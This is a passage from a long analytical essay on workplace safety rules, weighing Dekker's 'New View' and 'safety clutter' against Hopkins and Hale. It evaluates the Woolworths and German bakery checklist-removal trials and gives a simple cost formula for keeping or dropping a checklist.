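The clearest evidence that firms create much of their own safety bureaucracy comes from shipping and fish farming. In *How deregulation can become overregulation*, Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues (2020), including Dekker, found that companies had turned simple government regulations into overcomplicated safety systems. They trace the growth to three mechanisms: the wish to make work auditable, managers' insecurity about liability, and the way auditors work. The three reinforce one another. A regulation that only requires a firm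 to manage its risks leaves the firm to prove that it has done so. An auditor can check a signed form far more easily than a deckhand's skill, and a manager who fears a lawsuit has little reason to leave a form out.

Hale and colleagues describe a Dutch scheme in which employers, unions and professional bodies write catalogues of good practice and the government then repeals its own detailed rules. They note that the number of detailed rules does not fall, which suggests that looser laws may not reduce bureaucracy. But the scheme does change who writes the rules, which should at least make firms feel that the rules are theirs.

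Paperwork can also hide danger. In an article on his website, Dekker credits Barry Turner with arguing in 1978 that the arrangements organisations set up to control risk can help it grow unnoticed. In *When safety science meets the practitioners*, Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen propose, based mainly on theories of power and organisation, that standard safety systems may push aside what experienced workers know about their own ship or plant.

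Dekker's best example of workers bypassing the formal system comes from aircraft maintenance. A mechanic may have half an hour to turn round an aircraft with several faults, far from the base and without the right tools. He improvises, keeps unofficial notes and signs the job off. His supervisor takes the signature to mean that he followed the procedure, but the mechanic means that he got the job done despite the shortages. After an accident, investigators overlook these informal methods and see only "violations". Management disciplines somebody and repeats the rules, but the mechanics still don't have the tools.

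In that account, the shortage of time and tools causes the workaround. Deleting the procedure would make the signature more honest, but the aircraft would still be far from base with half an hour to go. The workaround matters to managers mainly as a symptom, and stricter enforcement is a mistake partly because it teaches mechanics to hide it better.

### Safety clutter

In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues, including Dekker, gave the name "safety clutter" to the build-up of paperwork, roles and tasks that people justify "in the name of safety" but that do not make the work itself safer. RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition in a position paper. In *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the 2018 paper, Rae and David Provan describe several kinds. Duplication means that two activities do the same job. Generalisation means that a requirement that suits some work spreads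 to work it doesn't suit, as when an office worker has to fill in a form meant for a building site. Overspecification means that an instruction gives more detail than the job needs.

Rae and his colleagues propose judging an activity by its contribution to safety, people's confidence in that contribution, and whether people agree about it. These criteria are reasonable, but Rae's remark that one of any two activities with the same function must be unnecessary goes too far. When two nurses check an insulin dose, both checks have the same function. If each nurse misses one wrong dose in 20 and they check independently, both will miss one in 400. If the second nurse only signs what the first has written, the pair still misses one in 20. The second signature is then clutter, though the ward's charts look the same in both cases.

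Staff agreement with a rule is an unreliable test of its value where disasters are rare, because the people who work under the rule may never see what it prevents, as with the cockpit door. Dekker concedes in *Employees: A Problem to Control or Solution to Harness?* that experts can misjudge their safety margins and that past success misleads them. Staff can probably judge well whether a form helps them with today's work, but not whether a precaution will matter once in thirty years.

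The clutter argument is strongest on how firms decide to add or remove safety requirements. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a software company's report of this research, none of the organisations in the study asked for evidence before adding a safety activity, which made adding easier than removing. Even attempts to simplify tended to produce an over-general form that fitted nothing well. Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, reports that construction firms are reluctant to remove requirements although they worry about bloated systems. If firms add requirements freely and rarely remove them, requirements will accumulate whether or not they are useful. One can think that a firm should ask the same questions about new forms as about old ones without accepting the rest of the New View.

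### What the safety anarchist proposes

Sidney Dekker makes the most provocative version of the case in his book *The Safety Anarchist*. His safety anarchist trusts "people more than process", coordinates with colleagues as equals, and pushes back against "petty rules and coercive compliance". Dekker argues that compliance now has less to do with protecting workers than with protecting their employers from liability. He also argues that many injury rates have stopped falling while the rules have multiplied, and that low rates of minor injury tend to go with a greater risk of deaths and disasters.

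The flat injury rates are weaker evidence than he suggests. Rates may level off because the easy improvements came first, and some of the rules may be keeping them from rising. A firm's minor-injury figures may also look excellent because workers have stopped reporting injuries, in which case the danger would come from the concealment.

Dekker's programme in *The Safety Anarchist* is milder than the title suggests. The subtitle, as listed by the publisher, Routledge, refers to "reducing bureaucracy and compliance", not abolishing them. One chapter is called "Anarchy versus anarchism". In ordinary political usage, anarchy is disorder, while anarchism is the belief that people can keep order among themselves without a ruler. Dekker told Risk21 that bureaucracies cope badly with novelty and diversity because they measure things in simplified ways, standardise their responses and centralise authority.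 This does not imply that workers may ignore any rule they dislike, or that every rule is petty. However, he does not explain in this summary how to recognise a petty rule, and an important one, such as the bedside insulin check, can look petty on a quiet evening.

Cooper reads the title literally, quoting the dictionary definition of anarchy as disorder and asking whether disorder can deliver a safe workplace. He adds that Dekker and Hollnagel want firms to stop managing safety or to hand responsibility for it to the workforce. He cites research that puts the risk of a fatal event at about one in 100 per exposure when individuals make decisions without constraints. His example is deep-sea fishing, where a skipper decides alone and keeps fishing as conditions worsen, and where fatal incident rates halve once formal safety structures are in place. Cooper calls this the clearest view yet of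 the two philosophies in action.

The fishing example is good evidence against having no safety system at all, but it is weaker evidence against Dekker, because he wants to move decisions away from bosses and a skipper is the boss of his boat and profits from the catch. A fairer test would compare two fleets with the same basic protections, one of which lets its deckhands adapt the detailed procedures or refuse to fish in bad weather. Cooper makes a fair point about moderate versions of the New View. Its advocates want to free people from bureaucracy, yet they also want organisations to monitor and record how work varies, which could itself become a demanding bureaucratic exercise. He mentions a Dutch registry of Parkinson's patients that closed because it required too much administrative work.

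### Why the person on the spot needs rules

Hopkins's *Risk-management and rule-compliance* makes a better argument for rules than the fear of disorder. It disputes the idea that modern risk management has made rules old-fashioned. Risk management means identifying a hazard, judging how likely and how severe the harm would be, and deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Hopkins argues that this gives very little guidance to the "end point" decision-maker, the person who has to act. He says organisations should therefore convert the results into rules for that person wherever possible. He regards risk management and rules as complementary, and draws on the BP Texas City refinery accident, the Buncefield fuel depot accident and the Australian standard for pipelines.

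A hypothetical fuel depot shows one reason why he is probably right. An operator considers filling a tank slightly above its mark and correctly estimates the chance of an explosion at one in 10,000. The risk on any one night is small, but suppose the company has 20 such tanks and fills each of them 500 times a year. If every operator makes the same reasonable decision, the company can expect one explosion a year. The company can work this out from its records, which the operator does not have in the control room, so it should do the calculation once and set a mark that operators must not pass.

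Dekker would reply that procedures "cannot dictate their own application", since somebody still has to judge whether a case is the one the rule describes. This is a serious problem for a smoke checklist, which covers many possible fires, but hardly a problem for a limit marked on a tank. Hopkins and Dekker seem to disagree more because they have different kinds of rules in mind than because they see workers differently.

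Hopkins also wants rules for people higher up, a point that the dispute over front-line workers tends to obscure. He considers it equally important to convert risk management into rules for investment and design decisions. He admits that this is more controversial, but observes that authorities have been willing to impose technical rules on companies. Such rules would limit the managers whose budgets leave mechanics without tools, so a critic of petty rules for workers could consistently support them.

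### When to enforce and when to adapt

French-speaking safety specialists call the two sides *sécurité réglée*, safety through design and rules, and *sécurité gérée*, safety through the expertise of people at the front line. FonCSI, a French industrial safety foundation, held a residential seminar in 2022 on how to combine them. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020), which Dekker again co-authored, is the most detailed attempt to do so from within the New View. It covers when safety staff should enforce alignment with the plan and when they should support adaptation.

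Provan and colleagues describe two modes of safety management. In centralized control, which they call "plan and conform", the organisation determines what is safe and then works to make everybody conform, through hazard analysis, controls, audits and incident reports. In guided adaptability, which they call "plan and revise", the organisation still plans, but treats every plan as incomplete and keeps looking for signs that it no longer fits. Provan and colleagues insist that guided adaptability builds on the foundations of centralized control, and that people who read resilience engineering as the opposite of control have misread it.

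The difference shows in what a safety adviser does all day. Under centralized control she writes procedures, checks compliance and closes incident reports, and she tends to become reactive and defensive because every open item counts against her managers. Under guided adaptability she:

- watches ordinary work without judging whether it complies;
- finds out what people are adapting to, such as a shortage or an outdated instruction;
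- decides which adaptations to reinforce and which to undermine;
- negotiates for staff, time or money where goals conflict;
- supports people who give up production for the sake of safety.

On any busy evening on the nurses' ward, she would see both changes to the medicine round. She would presumably support giving the diabetic patient her insulin first. She would oppose the doorway check and ask for a third member of staff at supper time so that the second nurse could reach the bedside.

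Provan and colleagues give safety professionals several warning signs to look for, including margins shrinking under production pressure and a wide gap between the plan and the work. Another is people becoming less certain about what is going on, which safety professionals should treat as a definitive sign of risk without waiting for an incident. The central decision, whether to "support change or require conformance", is still a matter of judgement, and they warn against underestimating its difficulty. They come closest to a principle when they discuss sacrifice. They want firms to celebrate the tender they lost because they had priced safety in, and the project that ran late to protect its margins. This suggests a rule of thumb, which they do not state, that an adaptation needs far more scrutiny when it gives up a safeguard for output than when it gives up output for safety.

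They acknowledge that the new role rests on their own interpretation of theory, and they call for case studies. They also report that there is no compelling empirical evidence that safety professionals, in their current role, improve their organisations' safety. If so, a scheme that depends on their judgement is somewhat risky.

### Keeping rules alive

Hale and Borys put less weight on one adviser's judgement and more on a routine. Their framework, which Hale and colleagues later applied to government regulation, is a cycle with nine steps:

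1. Monitor how people use the rules, and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate whether the rules work, including errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce the good rules.
4. Carry out the rules and deal with exceptions.
5. Redesign or scrap bad and superfluous rules.
6. For new or changed work, analyse the risks and decide which controls need a rule.
7. Write the rules.
8. Test and approve them, and store them where the organisation will not lose them.
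9. Train people to use the rules and to adapt them.

Most organisations probably think of rule-making as steps 6 to 9, but Hale and Borys start with the existing rules and treat step 2 as decisive. At that step, when somebody breaks a rule, the manager has to find out whether the fault lies in the rule or in the person before deciding to enforce the rule or rewrite it. This addresses the main weakness of the bottom-up model, that outsiders cannot tell an expert's variation from a careless one, by requiring somebody to ask. The framework also involves the people who follow the rules, especially in evaluating and writing them. Professionals such as doctors and pilots are especially likely to resist rules written by outsiders who know their work only superficially.

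Hale and colleagues use the cycle to explain why rules from a distant regulator often fail. The firm can no longer evaluate or scrap such a rule, so steps 2 and 5 drop out. Managers start by asking which regulations apply to them instead of which of their rules are working. Workers and supervisors then collude in bending the impractical ones, except when an inspector is there. On this account, heavy outside regulation can produce the token compliance that Dekker complains of, although by a different route. Hale and Borys offered the framework for testing in the field, so how well it worked was not yet known.

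Hale and colleagues classify rules as goals, process rules or action rules, in increasing order of detail, and the more detailed a rule is, the less skill people need to follow it. "Drive safely" leaves a person to work out what safe driving means and how to achieve it. "Release no more than 200 tons of mercury a year" leaves only the question of how, and "wear an approved hard hat" leaves almost nothing to work out. But it takes many more detailed rules to cover the same situations, and people who work under hundreds of them tend to stop thinking about risks that no rule mentions.

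Large firms with complex technology generally prefer goals and process rules because they have experts who can translate them into specific actions. Small firms have no such experts, so they usually ask for clear action rules. Studies found that small firms often ignore process rules or implement only the parts that seem like common sense to them. Hale and colleagues suggest that measurable goals, where they exist, may suit both.

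They also argue that unless someone above imposes an action rule, the people who face the risk have to make one up at each moment. This undercuts much of the dispute, because every action follows some rule and the question is who writes it and when. Hopkins's depot operator will stop filling at some point, and either the company sets that point in advance, using the records of 10,000 fillings, or he decides it himself during a night shift.

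### Which limits must hold

The critics' complaint that the New View loosens necessary limits would be much weaker if New View authors specified which limits they meant to keep. Their statements on the subject are brief enough to compare directly.

| Text | What its authors write about limits | Who decides which limits are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dekker, 2003 | Safety comes from skill at "judging when (and when not) and how to adapt"; adapting can "miss global system goals" | Skilled workers, with training and support |
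| Sidney Dekker, on the safety anarchist | Push back against "petty rules and coercive compliance" | People who trust people "more than process" |
| Provan and colleagues | Operations should stay within "safe operating boundaries" | Managers, safety staff and front-line workers, case by case |
| Provan and Rae | "Setting hard boundaries and safety margins" is a purpose of rules | Their list of purposes does not assign the decision |

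All of these sources include the idea of a limit except the summary of *The Safety Anarchist*, where the word "petty" at most implies it. Provan and Rae put it first in their list of what rules are for. But neither Dekker in 2003 nor Provan and colleagues name a limit that nobody may adapt, or give a test for finding one. Provan and colleagues expect safety staff to keep searching for where the boundaries are. That is reasonable advice for limits that are still unknown, but they do not distinguish these from limits that are already known, such as the maximum level in a fuel tank.

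The rest of the dispute suggests that a limit may be a good candidate for being fixed if a wrong departure does far more harm than needless compliance, if workers cannot see the danger from their position, or if other people rely on everyone keeping it. The case for fixing a limit is also stronger if the worker has a safe way out when the rule cannot work. The depot operator can stop filling, but the Halifax pilots had no such option because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

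People may stop keeping to a limit even when it is fixed, and on this point Dekker's 2003 paper is more useful to his critics than they acknowledge. He lists rules written for the worst case among the causes of drift. The worst case does not happen on most days, so these rules seem excessive and people are constantly tempted to relax them. The time and money saved are easy to measure, but the safety given up is not. Hard limits nearly always address the worst case, so daily experience gives people the least reason to follow the rules that matter most.

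## Experiments that removed rules, and evaluations of the new programmes

The most direct way to find out what a rule contributes is to remove it in some workplaces, keep it in others and compare the results. Researchers have done this in an Australian supermarket chain and a German bakery chain. Neither experiment involved high-hazard work such as flying aircraft or handling toxic chemicals, but both produced quantitative data, which the debate over procedures mostly lacks.

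### Thirty supermarkets in Queensland

Dekker once asked a room of managers and safety staff why firms don't drop the bureaucracy and let people do their jobs, if workers don't come to work to get hurt and their managers are competent. Somebody from the national safety team of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, answered "Why not?" Griffith University's Safety Science Innovation Lab, which Dekker founded, then designed a trial with the company's Queensland head office. Oberg explains in *The Woolworths Project*, her report to the company, that Woolworths wanted to try something new because its injury figures had not improved for five years and were starting to get worse. Staff also described its way of introducing safety programmes as "launch and leave", because nobody checked afterwards whether they worked.

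From September 2015 to October 2016, two researchers followed 30 stores in three groups of ten. The control stores carried on as before. In the removal-only stores, the company removed every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require, and managers ran safety as they saw fit. The workshop stores lost the same rules, but their managers also attended three Safety Differently workshops and got help managing the change.

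| | No workshops | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety rules kept | 10 control stores | No stores |
| Company safety rules removed | 10 removal-only stores | 10 workshop stores |

No store both held the workshops and kept its rules, so the trial could not show whether the workshops alone would have done just as well.

The stores mainly gave up the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, team talks and legal requirements such as fire evacuations. Managers in the 20 trial stores could keep any parts they liked, and 19 of the 20 stopped using it. One manager told the researchers that filling it in "does not improve the safety result". Stores in all three groups clearly disliked the pack. It is less certain that the pack was useless, since a single manager sees too few serious injuries to judge what prevents them. Still, it had not made people think much about safety.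 According to Oberg, team members often said they just followed the rules and did what they were told.

In the surveys, staff in the trial stores rated their managers higher than control staff did for giving people responsibility and building their skills. Staff in the workshop stores also felt significantly more in control of safety than staff in either of the other groups. At the first workshop, people said things like "there is nothing you can do about safety". Nine months later, the only thing they considered beyond their control was time, and they were quick to suggest ways of managing it. However, the researchers surveyed the 30 stores only halfway through the trial and at the end. Before the trial, they surveyed only seven pilot stores, so some of the differences between the groups may have existed already.

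Managers in the trial stores believed that head office now dealt with their requests for repairs and equipment faster, a change that had little to do with rules. One store reported that its box cutters were badly made and got to try different knives, and somebody asked why they had needed a research trial to get things replaced. Replacing a dangerous knife is the kind of hazard control that Leveson recommends, and it works whether or not anybody fills in a safety pack. Stores can't solve every problem by adapting locally, however. One manager described accidents and shortcuts caused by congestion from a large milk delivery, which head office refused to split because the order was 30 crates short of the minimum.

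Supporters of Safety Differently would most like to cite the injury result. The researchers compared each group's lost-time injuries (those that keep somebody off work) in the year before the trial and the year of the trial. Oberg reports a statistically significant fall in the workshop stores (p = .03, d = .86). Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about three times in 100, and the difference was 0.86 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider large. She writes that the programme probably explains the fall, but that the researchers cannot prove it.

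The result is weaker than these figures suggest. Oberg calls the study a controlled trial but does not say that the researchers allocated stores at random, and her lists suggest that the stores were grouped by district. Three pairs of stores have nearly the same place name, such as Sunnybank and Sunnybank Hills, and both stores in each pair are in the same group. Random allocation would produce that only about three times in 100. If the groups were districts, anything that happened in one district that year, such as the arrival of a good area manager, could have affected all ten of its stores.

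The number of injuries also seems to have been small. The text gives no counts, and the scale on the chart of lost-time injuries runs only from 0 to 3. Whether the chart shows totals or averages per store, a few more or fewer injuries could probably have changed the result. The study had three groups, and if nothing had really changed in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result in three independent tests would be about 14%. A significant fall in one group also does not show that it did better than the others. The researchers would have to compare the falls with each other, and Oberg does not make clear whether they did.

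She considers two other explanations. The first is that people sometimes behave differently when researchers pay attention to them. She argues that this would have affected all 30 stores, since all of them had the surveys, emails and observations. This only partly answers the objection, because the workshops gave some stores considerable extra attention. The second is that staff reported fewer of their injuries. She writes that no such change was noticeable, though unreported injuries are hard to notice. One manager complained that incidents could count against bonuses, which suggests that some managers had a motive not to report injuries, although managers in the control stores presumably had the same motive.

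The project's first question was what happens when rules are removed, and the removal-only stores test this most directly. Oberg reports a significant change in injuries only in the workshop stores, so removing the rules apparently had no detectable effect on injuries by itself. The rules may have been useless, or ten stores over one year may have been too few to reveal an increase or a decrease.

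The researchers' advice to Woolworths was more cautious than Dekker's question. They recommended slimming down the safety pack, moving its legal and administrative parts into an audit that managers already did, keeping team talks and a monthly safety theme, and offering the workshops more widely. Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship and Dekker was her main supervisor, so both had an interest in the outcome. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version of the study.

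### Two checklists in a German bakery chain

The bakery experiment was much better designed, although it was about sales and staff rather than injuries. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024) worked with a chain of 145 stores and about 2,000 employees that had 22 different in-store checklists. Workers estimated that they spent nearly five and a half hours a week on the checklists, and store managers estimated more than eight. The researchers interviewed 39 people in 22 shops about how long nearly every checklist took and how much it helped. Five took a lot of time for little benefit. Three of these could not be removed for political reasons, including one that required stores to send five rolls from every batch to headquarters, because the chain's reputation depends on its rolls.

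That left the operational checklist and the daily protocol. The checklist contained instructions and reminders that staff had to sign, item by item, every day. One item in December 2020 explained how to pick up a doughnut without scraping off the sugar. A weekly newsletter already gave stores the same information, so the checklist was a clear case of what the clutter researchers call duplication, and many workers found it somewhat insulting. The daily protocol was an end-of-shift form on which staff recorded the cash in each till, the products that had sold out, any IT problems and anything the next shift needed to know.

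In April 2021 the firm dropped both checklists in a random half of its stores. The researchers made sure the two halves were similar in size, sales, performance ranking and region. The chief operating officer sent staff in the stores without checklists a message saying that the firm trusted them to keep doing things properly. Before anyone knew which stores would lose the checklists, one of the researchers phoned all 15 regional managers and asked in which of their stores the change would work, and they picked about half.

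The experiment ran for ten months. The table compares the stores that lost the two checklists with those that kept them.

| Outcome | Stores without the two checklists | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 2.7% higher | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Customers | 2.3% more | Just short of that level |
| Waste and theft | No change | A rise of more than about 3.4% is unlikely |
| Undercover shoppers' scores | No change | A large fall is unlikely |
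| Store managers who quit | 5, against 10 | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Departures of untrained workers | About 20% higher | Could easily be chance |

The average effect on sales is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. It came entirely from the stores that the regional managers had picked, where sales rose by 5.2%. In the other stores the effect was zero. One store manager quit in the picked stores, against eight in comparable stores that kept the checklists. The difference in the sales effect between the picked stores and the rest is only moderately certain. Friebel and colleagues rely on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the regional managers predicted. This is reasonable because the researchers publicly registered the prediction before they had any results, but a two-sided test would give weaker support for the difference.

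The regional managers' success matters to the argument about who should write rules. Headquarters had imposed the same checklists on all 145 stores, as the top-down model would suggest, and this was wrong for roughly half of the stores. But removing the checklists did not help everywhere either. The regional managers, one level above the stores, knew where it would help. For 71% of the stores they picked, they cited the team's ability to cope with problems, often because its members communicated well. For 37%, they mentioned that staff would be happier without the forms. Measurable features of a store explained only about 17% of the variation in their predictions, so headquarters probably could not have identified these stores from its own records.

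Saved time does not seem to explain why removing two forms raised sales, because sales did not rise more in stores that had spent longer on the daily protocol. Surveys found that workers trusted headquarters more and felt more committed to their store. *When Checklists Backfire*, the Berlin research institute RFBerlin's summary of the March 2026 version of the study, reports that trust rose from 5.2 to 5.5 and commitment from 4.8 to 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. These increases are small, but similar in size to what a firm might hope for from a much more expensive scheme.

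Workers in the bakery trial did not report feeling any freer to make their own decisions, and they weren't. They still had to hand out free samples and serve customers in the prescribed way, undercover shoppers still checked on them, and about 20 other checklists stayed. The only change was that they stopped signing to confirm that they had followed the instructions. The trial is therefore good evidence for Dekker's complaint about paperwork, but it hardly bears on his proposal that workers should adapt procedures. The Woolworths trial removed the rules themselves, but its design was weaker.

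After the trial, the firm dropped the operational checklist in every store and brought back the daily protocol. Staff had been asked how far they agreed with removing each one, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Workers averaged 5.7 and store managers 6.0 for removing the operational checklist, but 4.9 and 3.1 for removing the daily protocol. The managers had been spending about 52 minutes a week on the protocol and still wanted it back, because it helped one shift coordinate with the next. Hale and colleagues had given coordination as one of the good reasons for a fixed rule.

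Departures fell by about a third among trained workers, who had served a three-year apprenticeship, but seemed to rise among untrained workers. RFBerlin presents that rise as a finding, although the 2024 paper treats it as statistically insignificant. The difference between the two groups is better supported (p = 0.02). It fits Hale and Borys's observation that detailed rules help novices who cannot yet judge a situation, and it suggests that a firm should be careful about removing rules for everyone at once.

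Friebel and colleagues estimate that the benefits were more than 50 times the cost, but they count the gain for all 145 stores, though only half lost their checklists during the trial. Counting only those stores gives a ratio of about 27 to one. The study is still a discussion paper, and RFBerlin warns that papers in its series may not have been peer reviewed.

### What a checklist is worth

The bakery researchers also offer a simple formula for deciding whether to remove a checklist. It starts with a problem, which could be a worker forgetting a step, a shift failing to pass something on or somebody cutting corners. The formula has five quantities:

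- p is the probability that the problem occurs.
- k is what the problem costs the firm if nobody catches it.
- m is the probability that the checklist leads somebody to catch the problem and solve it completely.
- c is the direct cost of using the checklist, mostly the time it takes.
- θ (the Greek letter theta) is the indirect cost, such as the loss of effort when people feel distrusted.

Without a checklist, the firm loses pk on average. With one, some problems get through, so it loses (1 − m)pk and also pays c and θ. Subtracting the cost without the checklist from the cost with it gives (1 − m)pk + c + θ − pk, which simplifies to:

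**Return from removing the checklist = c + θ − mpk**

Removing the checklist is worthwhile when the trouble it causes, c + θ, is greater than the average loss it prevents, mpk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c = 2, θ = 3, m = 0.5 and p = 0.01, where c and θ could be in euros each time somebody fills in the form. The return from removal is then 5 − 0.005k, which is positive only if the cost of a problem, k, is less than 1,000.

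| Cost of one problem (k) | Average loss prevented (mpk) | Return from removal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | −45 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | −4,995 |

The formula fits the firm's decisions fairly well. The operational checklist repeated the newsletter, so it probably caught very little (a low m), and workers resented it (a high θ). The daily protocol passed on information that the next shift could not easily get otherwise, and people minded it less. The regional managers' reasons also match terms in the formula. A team that communicates well has fewer problems for a checklist to catch, so p is low, and a team that hates forms has a high θ.

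The New View and its critics can both be right, because they are talking about different terms. Dekker's examples are mostly of forms with a high θ and a low m, such as a mechanic's signature for work that he could not do by the book. Leveson and Hopkins mostly write about cases where k is enormous. When m is zero, as with a second nurse who signs for an insulin dose without looking at it, removing the requirement is always better, however serious the problem would be.

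If paperwork can also hide danger, as Dekker argues, m could even be negative, meaning that people would catch fewer problems with the form than without it. If that were true of a chemical plant's permits, removing them would do more good the more dangerous the plant was. Somebody could test this for a particular form by measuring m, but people on either side seldom do.

The two costs may also differ between workplaces. Friebel and colleagues suggest that pilots may accept checklists because they know how serious a mistake can be, whereas a bakery worker who signs for the position of a doughnut knows that it hardly matters. If so, θ tends to be lower where k is high. This is another reason not to assume that what irritated bakery staff would also irritate an airline crew.

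### Whether anything shows that the New View reduces harm

Cooper claims that no peer-reviewed study shows the New View reducing injuries, relying mainly on two reviews of research on resilience engineering. One covered 472 articles, conference papers and book chapters and, by his account, reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. The other looked at 46 works on safety management and concluded that quantitative studies of whether the approach works were "entirely missing". He asks supporters for field experiments, or at least for comparisons over several years between more than 30 companies that have adopted the approach and similar companies that have not.

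Neither trial refutes him, and he seems to have been right on the narrow claim when he wrote in 2020. The Woolworths study measured injuries but apparently never went through peer review. The bakery study had a sound design, but it did not test Safety-II or Safety Differently, and it did not measure injuries.

But he goes further than this when he concludes that the New View's propositions lack substance, because an untested idea has not failed. His closest example of a failed test is from Australian construction, where firms have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These measure what an organisation does to manage safety, and researchers have rarely found a reliable link between them and actual safety. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to replace injury counts with counts of good things. But counting management activity is closer to the bureaucracy that Dekker attacks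 than to the skill he wants firms to rely on.

Supporters of Safety-II in health care make similar admissions. Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, think the approach has value, but they found few examples of interventions that had been developed from it, tested and evaluated. Much of the applied work describes in detail how staff do their jobs. Researchers using FRAM, Hollnagel's method for mapping variation, often struggle to show that the work they describe has improved. Verhagen and colleagues add that the method gives little guidance on what to do next. Its handbook advises analysts to "dampen" variation that is getting out of control, but the established ways of doing that constrain what people do, which is what Safety-II was supposed to move beyond.

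They also say it seems paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, a Safety-I measure, if its aim is to strengthen abilities such as learning and responding. They suggest borrowing methods from education, such as portfolios in which people document and reflect on what they can do. These could show whether a ward had become better at learning, but not whether its patients were any safer, which is presumably why a hospital would want the ward to learn. The paradox seems overstated, because a hospital that adopts Safety-II expects fewer patients to come to harm as a result, whatever definition of safety its managers prefer, and it can count those who do.

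Verhagen and colleagues also suggest that existing successes might count in Safety-II's favour. The Michigan Keystone project, which set out to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, introduced a checklist and a cart with all the supplies, and encouraged nurses to speak up. They propose that it worked partly because teams had to redesign their daily routines and adapt the checklist to their own units. This is plausible, and it would be worth testing by giving some units a fixed checklist and others one that they could change. Until then, Cooper could just as fairly claim the project for Safety-I, since it used a checklist to prevent a known harm and its organisers measured success by counting infections.

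This assessment dates from early 2022 and covers only health care, so a later trial could have changed its conclusion. The 2026 summary of the bakery study does not change it, because the outcomes are still sales, staff turnover and attitudes.

Much of Cooper's case depends on a contrast with traditional methods, which he says are supported by decades of studies. But Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) write in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that systematic reviews keep finding many publications on every safety theory and very few evaluations of whether it works, most of them poor. In their view, researchers have no empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety over any other.

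Rae and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers bring an idea into safety science from another field, industry adopts it before anyone has tested it, and a large literature then elaborates it without making new predictions. One example is the "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe, which regulators in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries rely on. After twenty years of academic discussion, there was almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. Another example is Leveson's accident model, STAMP. They add that nobody has found a case in which STAMP and Hollnagel's FRAM make different, testable predictions. They make the same criticism of Safety-II, resilience engineering and behavioural safety.

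The inclusion of behavioural safety is awkward for Cooper. In these programmes, workers observe one another and score how safely they behave. He calls this one of the most effective and successful paradigms in the history of safety science, citing a paper of his own, and recommends a related method, Organisational Behaviour Management, to New View advocates. His affiliation is BSMS, a company in Indiana, and he declares no competing interests. Cooper reports that Dekker trademarked the name "Safety Differently", which the workshops in the Woolworths trial carried. He asks whether theorists should have to publish their experimental results before they market products based on them. It's a good question, and it applies to both men. Their interests don't make either of them wrong, but they are a reason to want evaluations by people who sell neither approach.

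Rae and colleagues are not neutral either, since Rae helped supervise the Woolworths study and Provan has written in favour of guided adaptability. These ties make their criticism of Safety-II more credible. As a remedy, they propose seven commitments, including observing work directly, describing it before prescribing changes, preferring real cases to worked examples and treating practitioners as partners. They also want researchers to study work rather than accidents, because accidents are rare and researchers see only accounts that investigators have already filtered and interpreted.

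These commitments would probably improve a lot of research. But none of the seven requires anyone to compare outcomes between workplaces that use a method and workplaces that don't, although the lack of such evaluations is one of the authors' main complaints. The authors do promise to turn dogmatic assertions into predictions and test them. The bakery trial is a decent model for this, as the researchers first consulted the people doing the work, then randomised a single change, and obtained the regional managers' predictions before the results were in.

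### What shops can show about rare disasters

Friebel and colleagues found no sign of more problems in the stores that lost their checklists, but they add that some problems are rare and hard to observe. The trial was too small to provide much information about these. If an event never happens in n years of observation, the data can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n a year. About 72 stores went without the checklists for ten months, which makes 60 store-years. Even if no disaster happened in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in every 20 store-years. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 disaster-free store-years, which the whole chain would need more than 200 years to accumulate.

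The checklist formula shows the same danger. With the same invented costs as before, but a problem that occurs once in 100,000 uses and costs 100 million, the checklist prevents an average loss of 500 per use, so removing it costs the firm a net 495 per use. Yet in 99,999 of every 100,000 uses nothing would have gone wrong anyway, and the firm saves 5 each time. A manager who tried removing the checklist for a year would almost certainly conclude that the change had been a success.

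The bakery's method of choosing which checklists to drop would be especially risky in a place like a fuel depot, because it depended on staff being able to see what the checklists were for. In a depot that has never had an explosion, a survey might well find that the check against overfilling takes a lot of time and hardly ever helps. The bakery's two checklists were chosen for the same reasons.

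Ten months or a year is also a short time for drift to develop. The bakery's sales gains did not fade during the trial, which is reassuring about the effect on morale. But the insulin check on the nurses' ward shrank over months, and a trial that measured only injuries would not have detected this until the patient collapsed.

Shop experiments are still useful for dangerous industries. They can show that a firm is paying for duplicate forms, that staff do not immediately stop doing their jobs properly when they no longer sign for them, and that some supervisors know which teams need more structure. A refinery could run the same experiment on its paperwork about catering, parking and office chairs.

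A firm can measure how well its checks against disasters work without waiting for a disaster. A fuel depot can feed a false high reading to the control room and see whether the operator stops filling. A hospital can plant wrong insulin doses in a training exercise and count how many the second nurse catches. Forty such tests would give better evidence of whether a check works than many years without an accident. If the second nurse catches almost none of the planted errors, the hospital has good reason to stop requiring her signature, but it then needs another way to catch wrong doses.

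## Observations and surveys of workers who depart from procedures

Most of what researchers know about how people treat safety rules comes from watching them at work or asking them about it. This evidence bears on three claims that people often conflate: that workers commonly depart from procedures, that badly designed rules cause many of these departures, and that the departures are harmless. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, nurses might skip a well-designed check every day, and patients might suffer for it. The studies provide strong evidence that departures are common and fair evidence that badly designed rules cause many of them. They don't show that departures are harmless, and some of the best studies suggest otherwise.

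### How often people depart from procedures

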